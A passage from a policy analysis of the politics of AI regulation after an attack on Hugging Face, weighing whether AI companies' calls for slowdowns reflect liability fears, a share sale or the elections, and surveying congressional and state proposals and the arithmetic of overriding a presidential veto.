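A company that called for caution after the attack may have been protecting itself from lawsuits. Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic that they faced "massive product-liability exposure", and that it was good business to trade some power for reliability. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, suspects another motive. She told The Indian Express that when the harm is spectacular, companies describe their systems as surprising and hard to control, which makes them look like worried guardians instead of the party at fault. Both explanations could be true even if nobody's estimate of the risk had risen.

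Fear of lawsuits is also a weak safeguard against the worst disasters, as Ball admits. Even Anthropic, which the press expected to be worth more than $2 trillion when it went public, could conceivably pay for the damage from the internet takeover that Amodei fears, but not for a million deaths. Sacks's and Zuckerberg's confidence in liability therefore makes more sense if the worst plausible disaster would be very expensive than if it would be deadly.

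Anthropic's planned share sale is a second reason for doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slower race might preserve its lead. But Altman, whose company was losing ground to Anthropic by Karpf's account, agreed with Amodei, and so did Musk. A slowdown can't both protect the leader and let the others catch up, so either they disagreed about its effect or at least one of them wasn't acting only for competitive advantage.

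Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November after warning buyers that it would have to balance safety against profit. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that the delay cost the company less than critics of regulation might expect.

The election's influence is the hardest to separate from the attack's. Sacks called the slowdown proposals a possible "election-season psyop", meaning a campaign to manipulate voters. Amodei's second essay and the OpenAI proposal both came out on 30 November, four weeks after Democrats won Congress. By then a federal law was more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it, whatever it thinks of the danger. Amodei can't have had that motive for his June proposals, because few people in Washington were considering anything similar at the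 time.

### Congress after the elections

The new majority has made binding rules more likely without changing many opponents' minds. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues also report that Lori Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, the danger that worried Amodei in September. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to stop deployment of catastrophically risky models.

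In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI development a national emergency, and a campaign group called Irreplaceable began spending at least a million dollars to demand a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that even people who want to "let it rip" now recognise that their position isn't tenable. Aroneanu is paid to make this case, but some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down.

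States have also continued to pursue AI rules. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back the disclosure bill that the White House opposed in February. Broadband Breakfast describes Trahan's rewrite as one in a series of setbacks for the technology industry, which still wants one national standard.

Libertarians at the Cato Institute still favor light rules too. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects many members to want heavy-handed regulation, but notes that any law has to survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so if everyone votes they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. They would need four Republican senators just to get most bills to a final vote.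 Trump's opinion of the danger therefore matters more to American AI law over the next two years than anyone else's, and he has given no sign that the attack on Hugging Face changed it for long.
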